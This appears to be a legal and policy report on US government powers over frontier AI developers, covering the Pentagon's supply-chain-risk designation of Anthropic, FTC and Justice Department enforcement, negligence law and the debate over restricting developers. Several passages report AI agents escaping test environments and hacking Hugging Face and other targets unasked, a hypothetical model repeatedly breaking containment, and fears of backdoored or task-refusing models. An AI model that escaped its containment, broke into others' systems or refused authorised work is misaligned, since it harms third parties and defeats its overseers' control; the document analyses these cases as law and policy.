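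In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on 20 February, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and relied on the statute's power to "regulate … importation". Chief Justice John Roberts treated a tariff as a form of tax. The Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and he found nothing in the statute's list of emergency powers that granted it to the president. The government had collected more than $200 billion from the tariffs by the time of the ruling, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

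The six justices in the majority split over the major questions doctrine, as Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) explains. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on it, while Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. Roberts wrote that there is "no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes", as quoted by Reason (2026), but only three justices supported that part of his reasoning. The Regulatory Review concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous.

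This split would not help the government much if it tried to halt a domestic training run. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would look for clear permission from Congress. The other three justices in the majority would ask what the words ordinarily mean, and neither IEEPA nor the Defense Production Act mentions unsafe software. Kavanaugh, who dissented, has argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, but he could still apply it to a data centre in Texas. The government's best reply would be that stopping one training run for a few weeks is a far smaller step than taxing imports from most of the world. That might persuade some of the justices that no major question arose, but the government would still need statutory language that covers the order.

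The emergency statute expressly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" foreign transactions, so after the tariff ruling, a ban on dealings with Moonshot has a much stronger legal basis than a tax on those dealings.

### What the government can demand as a customer

An agency that buys AI can set almost any lawful condition in the contract. It could require a developer to report break-ins within 24 hours, undergo an outside security audit or let government testers examine a model during training. If the developer broke these terms, the agency could withhold payment, cancel the contract or sue. The terms would bind only a company that accepted the contract, and it could usually leave when the contract ended.

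The federal government has so far used its purchasing power for other purposes. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending for the president, issued instructions requiring AI contracts to protect government data and make it easier for agencies to change suppliers. The instructions exempt national security systems. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Neither document sets conditions on how developers secure future training runs.

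To loosen developers' restrictions, Hegseth instructed the Pentagon on 9 January 2026 to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepted the clause could not restrict military uses that the law allowed.

### How the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

The dispute began as a negotiation over that clause. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon had cleared it for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin found in the California order that these limits existed only as written terms, because Anthropic could neither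 see how the military used Claude nor enforce them technically.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. At the February meeting Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) reports that some senators called the combination "incoherent". Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

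Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving those that depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, whether or not it concerned defence.

Congress created the supply chain risk designation in 10 U.S.C. § 3252 after concerns that global supply chains exposed military systems to attack. The defence secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify congressional committees. Pentagon regulations also require an intelligence risk assessment. The secretary can exclude a company only from certain national security systems, and cannot forbid contractors to do unrelated business with it. Using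 the section against an American company appears to be unprecedented, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026).

Emil Michael, who now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, made the written case for the designation in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model might contain backdoors. He also wrote that the risk had grown as the company insisted on its terms and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

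Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had also designated it under a second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that the two sections give separate authority for separate decisions. The California court suspended the § 3252 designation on 26 March. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it heard the case. It weighed military needs during an active conflict against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

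### Why the courts disagreed

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, had given it no chance to respond before acting and had violated § 3252. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it. Any update would be a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers would test before use. The government's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust the company.

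On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The definition of a supply-chain risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that the court relied on Anthropic's control over training and on earlier cases in which Claude had refused government requests, even though the company had since resolved them.

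Much of the difference comes from the statutes. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and it is hard to call a supplier an adversary for arguing openly over contract terms. Section 4713 refers to "any person" and includes manipulation of a product as well as sabotage. But Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

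Henderson's argument is stronger. A general who depends on one supplier's model has reason to worry that its successor will refuse orders. But the Pentagon can test the successor before installing it and, as Lin noted, can buy from another supplier. Officials can do either without treating a disclosed restriction as manipulation.

The § 4713 designation remains in force, so defence contractors cannot use Anthropic's products in their work for the department. ETV Bharat reports that the ruling does not bar the company from the rest of the government. Lin's injunction against the other designation is permanent, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the administration opposed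 the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Using a security power as leverage

In an ordinary negotiation, the Pentagon could at worst have stopped buying from Anthropic, which would have cost the company a contract worth up to $200 million. By designating the company, Hegseth also threatened its sales to everyone who works for the military. Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The designation therefore put far more money at risk than the contract was worth, and officials used that threat to try to change a contract term.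 Michael's email of 4 March suggests that they would still have bought Claude if Anthropic had agreed to the change.

Officials could use the same leverage for safety. They might threaten to designate a developer a supply-chain risk unless it improves the security of its weights. The D.C. Circuit's broad reading would help them, since a thief who could alter a model would plainly be such a risk. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about which conduct counts. A developer that can't tell a security demand from a political one may comply with both. It may also keep quiet about its models' limits, since Michael cited Anthropic's statements to the press as evidence against the company.

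### From Monday to Friday

Suppose that on a Monday an employee of an American developer shows officials evidence that a model in training keeps escaping from its test environment. The company is training it in its own data centre in Texas, and its executives say they have the problem under control. Officials want the training run to stop by Friday.

Officials would probably ask the developer first. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after such a request in June, and this developer might also prefer a short pause to a dispute. If it refused, they would have these options.

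| Power | Finding they would need | Possible result by Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: information | They need the information to administer the Act or assess industry's capacity for defence | Demands for records and perhaps an inspection; training continues |
| Defense Production Act: priority order | The contract promotes national defence | An order for computing time or model access, which might slow the training |
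| Defense Production Act: allocation | Defence needs exceed the supply of computing power | An order to use the chips for something else, open to immediate challenge |
| Emergency economic powers | A threat from abroad and a foreign interest in the property | A freeze on any foreign party's dealings; training continues |
| Rules on foreign technology | An unacceptable risk from a supplier tied to a foreign adversary | None, because the developer is American |
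| Supply-chain-risk designation | A risk that someone will manipulate the product, and an urgent national security need to skip advance notice | Exclusion from defence contracts; training continues |

Purchasing powers would work fastest. Some agencies blocked Claude on Friday 27 February, the day of Trump's announcement, and by the end of the next week the Treasury no longer had any Anthropic models. But Anthropic could keep training new models throughout.

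If foreign hackers had caused the escapes, the president could more easily declare an emergency and freeze the hackers' property. He would still have no clear power over the chips, which belong to the American company the hackers attacked.

The allocation order is the only item in the table that could directly stop the run, and only if the Defense Production Act is still in force. Officials might sign it by Thursday, but they would have to claim a shortage of computing power when their real concern was the model, and a judge who read the employee's evidence would see the mismatch. An order that cited no statute would face the same obstacle as Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which the Supreme Court struck down because Congress had not authorized it.

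Even an unlawful order might delay the training. The California court took 17 days to suspend Anthropic's designation, though a judge can act within hours in an emergency. A developer that obeyed the order while it sued would lose training time waiting for a ruling, and one that kept training would risk prosecution if the order turned out to be valid. By Friday, officials would know that continuing the run could endanger the public, but none of these statutes lets them order a halt on that finding.

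## Enforcing existing law after harm is done

Federal agencies can also act against a developer after its models have caused harm, using consumer-protection and computer-crime laws that predate frontier AI. Trump prefers this to new regulation. If a model accidentally breaks into a computer system, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is better placed to act than the Justice Department, because it doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the harm.

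### Unfairness and deception

The FTC enforces section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. A company can break the unfairness rule without saying anything false. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC use that rule against Wyndham, a hotel group whose weak security had allegedly allowed hackers to steal guests' card details.

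The FTC could similarly argue that running hacking agents behind weak barriers is unfair to the people whose data the agents reach. It would have to show an injury to consumers, which is harder when the victim is a technology company such as Hugging Face, although the FTC has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers. The developer would reply that testing models for dangerous skills protects the public.

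A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect their choices. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

To gather evidence, the FTC can send a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents, written answers or sworn testimony. Under section 6(b) of the Act, it can also order companies to answer questions for a study, even if the study has no specific law enforcement purpose. National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders* (2026) explains that a recipient of either can petition to limit or quash it. If a company ignores a 6(b) order, the FTC can sue to enforce it and seek penalties. In October the commission voted 2–0 to send such orders to nine companies about personalised pricing. It could use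 the same kind of order to ask every frontier developer how it contains its test agents. Unlike the Defense Production Act's reporting power, section 6(b) has no expiry date.

Many FTC cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts binding conditions without admitting that it broke the law. These orders often last 20 years, and each violation of an order can bring a civil penalty of more than $50,000.

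### How a broken promise becomes a deception case

Voluntary commitments gain legal force mainly through deception law. The FTC's case against Twitter, now X, shows how this happens.

1. **The company made a public promise.** Twitter's privacy policy told users that it had administrative, physical and electronic measures to protect their information from unauthorised access.
2. **Its practice fell short.** In 2009 hackers twice gained administrative control of Twitter. One of them used a program that guessed passwords until it found an employee's, a common dictionary word. Someone then sent a message from Barack Obama's account offering his followers a chance to win free petrol.
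3. **The FTC compared the promise with the practice.** It alleged that Twitter had not taken basic steps, such as requiring strong passwords or locking an account after repeated wrong guesses, and that its promise was therefore misleading.
4. **The company settled.** Under an order that became final in 2011, Twitter could not mislead users about security or privacy for 20 years. It also had to run a security programme and have an independent assessor examine it every two years for ten years. It paid no fine.
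5. **The company broke the order.** Twitter had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then used them to target advertisements. In 2022 it paid $150 million and accepted a stricter order.

An Accord signatory could end up in the same position if its website told business customers that an independent auditor checks its safety controls when it had not hired one. The FTC would have a simple case, because the claim would be specific and false, and a bank choosing a supplier would probably care about it.

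But suppose the company says only that it supports the Accord, and one of its test agents then breaks into a hospital's computer systems. The FTC would have to show that customers took the statement as a promise of effective containment and that it affected their decision to buy. Neither is obvious, because the Accord does not guarantee that the controls will work. A promise that a company "will aim to" do something is even harder to enforce, because it is deceptive mainly if the company never really intended to try.

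Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns signatories that regulators and private parties might sue them for deceptive practices if they break their commitments. The Securities and Exchange Commission could also act if a listed company broke its promise in a way that amounted to a material misrepresentation. Investors may care more than chatbot users about whether a developer can contain its agents, since an incident could lead to lawsuits and lost contracts. Anthropic applied in October to sell shares to the public, while OpenAI has ruled out doing so this year, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. The two companies could therefore face different legal risks for breaking the same promise.

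### The FTC's investigation of AI companies

The FTC took the first steps in its investigation before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, according to a person with knowledge of the inquiry cited in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September. A senior official told Reuters it was industry-wide and covered Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyse their security incidents (Infobae, *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*, 2026). The FTC did not say whether it had found any violation (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

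On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*) reports that the agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC would need both sets of documents for a case like the one against Twitter, the first to show what the companies did and the second to show what they had told customers.

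The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). In its share-sale filing, made public the same day, Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models, and that the company would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny. By 4 November the FTC had announced no legal action against either company, Infobae reports.

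Chairman Andrew Ferguson's statements suggest that he prefers deception cases to unfairness cases. In August he said that the FTC's work on AI had focused on companies whose marketing promised more than their products delivered. He contrasted this with the Biden administration's practice of pursuing AI tools because someone might use them illegally, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Under the policy on political bias that the FTC proposed in July, a company that advertised a neutral chatbot but secretly steered its answers could also face a deception case, according to Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* (2026).

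On 15 September, Ferguson said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption set off all his "alarm bells", because they were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had proposed slowing AI development and letting rivals coordinate on safety without breaching competition law. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. His preference for existing law has some basis, since a start-up can comply with a ban on false advertising more cheaply than with a licensing system. But a developer could sincerely want a rule that also protects it from competition, so his suspicion does not settle whether the rule is needed.

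He also sees agents as tools, rejects the idea that they "break loose" with wills of their own, and thinks the developers who instruct them should be liable for the harm. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports that he also suggested using the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches. That authority doesn't fit these incidents well, because breach-notice rules mostly apply to a company that has lost its own customers' data, and in July the developer's agents broke into someone else's systems.

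### Who commits the crime when an agent breaks in

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, one of the statutes that Trump told prosecutors in June to prioritise. Its broadest provision makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Other provisions punish damage, including reckless or accidental damage if prosecutors prove that the person intentionally broke in. Without that proof, they must show that the person deliberately sent a program or command to cause the damage.

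Courts have already dealt with a program that got out of its author's control. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed thousands of computers. He said he had not meant to do any damage. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter computers without permission, and the statute did not require intent to cause damage. A developer whose agent escapes from a test could say that it intended neither the entry nor the damage.

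The AI agent can't commit the offence, because the statute applies only to people and organisations. A company can be guilty if an employee commits a crime at work, at least partly for the company's benefit, but prosecutors still have to find an employee who had the necessary intent. Judges have generally refused to infer an intent to break the law by combining what different employees knew.

| Situation | Has anyone committed a computer-access offence? |
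|---|---|
| A customer tells an agent to break into a bank | Yes, the customer; the developer only if it knowingly helped |
| An engineer tells an agent to break into a company that has not agreed to a test | Yes, the engineer, and probably the developer |
| An engineer sets up a practice target, and the agent enters a real system instead | Probably not, because nobody intended that entry |
| Staff know that the agent has escaped before, and repeat the test unchanged | Uncertain; this may be reckless, but the entry must be intentional |
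| Staff see the agent inside a real company's system and let it continue | Probably, from the time they decide to let it continue |

Ferguson's view that an agent is a tool works well for the first two situations but less well for the third. He has said that audit logs showed the systems following instructions, but an instruction to pass a hacking test is not necessarily an instruction to break into a real company to do so. Prosecutors would have to show that the person who gave the instruction to pass the test knew, or was practically certain, that the agent would break into a company.

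Prosecutors may find it easier to convict someone of hiding an incident than of causing one. In 2022 a jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing an FTC investigation after he concealed a theft of users' data. Now that the FTC has demanded documents about security incidents, an AI executive who withheld or falsified them could face similar charges, even if the incidents were accidents.

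Victims can also sue under the computer-crime statute, but they have to show the same intent. The statute expressly bars suits over negligent software design, which rules out the most natural complaint against a developer whose agent was badly contained.

### The Justice Department's task force

Attorney General Todd Blanche created the Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October, and the Justice Department announced it on 5 November. The task force is separate from Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force but acts as the department's main contact with it. Two senior officials, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, lead the task force, and the FBI and five department divisions have representatives on it, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

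The task force's job is to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend priorities, and write guidance for prosecutors on unlawful conduct and on companies' compliance measures. At the task force's request, prosecutors should notify it when they begin an AI investigation and before they file charges or settle. Blanche wrote that notification should not slow cases down, and prosecutors can skip it in an emergency. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) expects some delay anyway and notes that notification gives a company's lawyers another office to lobby.

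The memorandum is mainly about outsiders who misuse AI. It names foreign states, international criminal organisations, and "individual or corporate actors engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct". A developer is a corporate actor, so the task force could handle a case against one that knowingly let its agents hack other companies. But an agent's accidental escape is not obviously misuse, and Blanche did not mention such incidents in the announcement. He spoke of keeping the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

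Weiss said the department would also press companies to maintain internal safeguards over how their systems behave, and would strengthen routine reporting on the technology's risks. The department can do some of this without a new statute, because prosecutors already consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to charge it. A developer with good containment and prompt reporting would have a better chance of avoiding charges. This incentive for caution is weaker if a developer's lawyers think no employee had the intent required for a crime.

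The new group also absorbed the staff and open matters of an earlier AI task force, whose main work was to challenge state AI laws. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the January memorandum that created the earlier task force, objects to "State-by-State regulation". The same officials may therefore have to pursue unlawful conduct by developers while opposing some state attempts to regulate them.

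### Voluntary standards in negligence law

A person or company harmed by a developer's AI agent can sue for negligence under state law without waiting for a federal agency to act. The claimant must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the damage through that failure. Judges and juries decide what was reasonable partly by looking at what other companies in the same business do.

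Industry practice is evidence of reasonable care, but not a complete defence. In a 1932 case, the tugboat *T.J. Hooper* and another tug lost the barges they were towing in a storm. The tugs had no working radios and had missed the weather warnings. The owners argued that they had followed normal practice, since most tug operators did not supply radios. Judge Learned Hand ruled against them, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

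The Accord could affect a negligence case in similar ways. If Microsoft, which did not sign it, had no outside auditor, a victim could point out that six other companies had agreed to hire one. Arnold & Porter warns that voluntary standards can come to define reasonable care for companies that never accepted them, and can also end up in insurance and supply contracts. A signatory could cite its audits as evidence of care, but a jury might still find it negligent for leaving a hacking agent connected to the internet.

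This also gives developers a reason to write weak standards, because a company that meets even a low industry standard can cite its compliance to a jury. Many victims would also struggle to recover their losses, because courts in many states reject negligence claims for purely financial harm. A company that spent a month checking its servers after an agent broke in might recover nothing if the agent had damaged no property.

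### What existing law can do before the next incident

Officials can enforce existing law without writing a new rule, and they can judge what a company did instead of predicting how a new technology will fail. Careful developers bear little of the burden of others' mistakes. Officials can also apply existing law to new products, and an FTC order can cover a model as well as the advertising for it. In 2021, for example, the FTC required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models it had built with users' photos after the company misled users about how it used the technology.

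The main weakness of enforcing the law after harm is that it is slow. Twitter's order became final about two years after the hackers got in, while Ferguson has said leading AI developers release models almost weekly. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer-protection laws, accusing it of misleading users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety. In November California's attorney general sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it had failed to contain its experimental systems. OpenAI disputes the claims, and the case may show how far existing state law applies to an escaped agent.

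The penalties are also weak at first. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. In 2021 the Supreme Court barred it from recovering consumers' money through its usual power to seek injunctions. A developer may still fear a 20-year order or the loss of customers, but it can often expect to pay the government nothing for its first broken promise.

Enforcement also depends on the officials in charge. Ferguson, who helps lead the president's task force, has said that Trump will set the government's AI policy. If the FTC concentrated on Anthropic and ignored similar conduct by other developers, those developers would have less reason to improve their safeguards.

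The FTC can sometimes act before an injury occurs, because unfair practices include those likely to cause one, and the agency can ask a court to block a violation that is about to happen. If an employee in Texas showed that a model in training kept escaping, the FTC could argue that the model would soon reach consumers' data. The agency would have to prove this to a judge separately for each company. If the case rested on deception instead, the natural remedy would be an order to stop claiming that the tests were secure, and the company could keep running them.

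An FTC consent order binds only the company that signed it. For example, if OpenAI agreed to cut its test agents off from the internet for the next 20 years, Meta and xAI could still leave theirs connected. To require a safeguard from every developer, the FTC would need to write a general rule, which usually takes years under its statute, or Congress would need to pass a new law.

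## The case that government should not restrict developers

President Trump and his adviser David Sacks oppose a general system of federal rules for AI developers. Opponents of restriction make five main arguments: delay would hand the lead to China, officials know too little, rules protect large companies, officials would abuse their power, and developers already have enough reason to be careful. The last argument, if correct, would make every new restriction unnecessary. The other four count mainly against restrictions that are slow, rigid, costly or arbitrary.

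### Who opposes what

People in this debate often confuse three positions: that government should add no restrictions, that only Congress should add them, and that the executive branch should use the powers it already has.

Trump comes closest to wanting no restrictions. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax", Hindustan Times reports, and has argued that the United States must keep its lead because "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Kumari (2026), *AI slow down*. Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". But neither man wants to exempt developers from existing law. Sacks would keep product liability, and Trump points to the Justice Department and the FBI. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also thinks developers should be liable for harm their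 agents do. They resist rules that a developer must satisfy before it trains or releases a model.

Meta's position is close to theirs. Mark Zuckerberg signed the voluntary Accord and called it a start. According to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, says alignment could become the "gating factor for scaling" at Meta. That would be a limit the company set for itself.

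Others object to how the administration has acted but want Congress to legislate. Representative Lori Trahan condemned the limits on GPT-5.6 because no law authorised them, but she plans to push for independent experts to test leading models against safety standards. Jonathan Iwry, the Wharton scholar who called those limits "backdoor" licensing, also criticised the method, which does not mean he opposes every restriction. OpenAI has called for national rules, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed principles for a federal statute.

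Few people argue that the executive should generally act without Congress, but officials have done so. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, Sacks made the administration's case the next day and said the ball was "in Anthropic's court", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). He can support an emergency order and still consistently oppose routine approval, but he can't also say that government should never stop a release.

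### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Much of the argument since September has been about a developer's essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that in July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

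He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step on its own and asked governments to require it of others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
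3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models. In November he went further on legislation but still rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier.

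Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI welcomed the September essay. Sacks replied the next day that nothing was stopping them and that they should "go ahead". His post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints, contains most of the case against restriction in a few paragraphs.

### Whether delay would hand the lead to China

The argument about China is that the country with the best models will gain a large military and economic advantage, that Chinese developers are close behind, and that American rules would slow American companies without slowing Chinese ones. Sacks has put the lead at only six to nine months, so that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. He also thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement, and early reactions support him. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described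 Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Most estimates put the gap at four to nine months. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported a British government estimate of four to seven months for leading open models, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the same month, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. Kimi ranked third on one index in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

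The size of the US lead over China also depends on the unit of measurement. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated in October that the best Chinese models trailed by 3% on one benchmark, LiveBench, scoring 81.1 against 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). On another, the Artificial Analysis index, the leading American model later scored 65 and the leading Chinese model 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. That article suggests the gap could widen to nine months because of tighter controls on chips and distillation. Neither benchmark's scores can be converted directly into months, because a gap of a few points may take a long time to close or almost none.

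Suppose Chinese developers trail American ones by seven months, and every American model must wait 30 days for a review before release. If American developers keep training their next models during the wait, each release comes a month later than it otherwise would. The gap between released models shrinks once, from seven months to six, and stays there. A review would have to last about seven months to eliminate the lead.

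But if the developer must stop all work during each review, it would lose four months a year with four major releases, and a seven-month lead would disappear in less than two years. A licensing office with a long queue could do similar damage. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks expects this from what he calls a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans wait for driving licences, and points out that federal regulators can take years to approve drugs and aircraft.

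Even these calculations assume that Chinese developers advance at the same speed whatever American developers do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. Chinese companies learn from released American models through distillation, buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, and copy methods that others have shown to work. The article estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American developers hold back a model for a month, their Chinese rivals also wait a month to learn from it.

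Anthropic says new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect from its models by 90–99%. If the reduction is real and lasts, delaying a release will do less to slow Chinese developers, because they would learn less from the release anyway. But they should also fall further behind, which would leave more time for a review.

Limits on computing power would shorten the lead more, though less than one might expect. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same, giving up half of America's computing power would shorten the lead by a little over three months. The figure is rough, but it indicates how severe a rule would have to be to shorten the lead substantially.

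Even a shorter delay could drive customers away from American companies. The three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were all Chinese in October, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. Buyers who can't get the newest American model may try a cheap Chinese one, although they could also keep using the previous American model.

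The best reply to the argument about China is that its supporters never say how large a lead would be enough. Amodei accepts that democracies must not slow down by more than their lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough and found no clear answer. She argues that, without one, people anxious about losing rely on weak evidence. For example, they cite the fact that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and Chinese developers mainly lack advanced chips. People also cite researchers who have returned to China, but of 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

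Marcus points out in *An open letter to David Sacks* that federal rules also cannot explain how China caught up so far, because the United States had hardly any. Sacks also weakened his own case in September, when he told Anthropic and OpenAI that he would support their decision to slow down. A voluntary slowdown would delay them by as many months as a compulsory one of the same length.

The argument therefore counts against long or open-ended approval processes and an American pause of a year or more. It has little force against a 30-day review with a firm deadline, and almost none against a duty to report security incidents, which doesn't delay a release. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that the most discussed state laws, in California and New York, focus on a few duties for the largest companies, such as disclosing what their models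 may and may not do.

Recursive self-improvement could change this, because if AI makes its own development much faster, a month's delay might lose more capability than it does today. But Sacks himself notes that Anthropic and OpenAI say their lead is widening for this reason, and Amodei wants to slow self-improvement that outpaces its developers' understanding.
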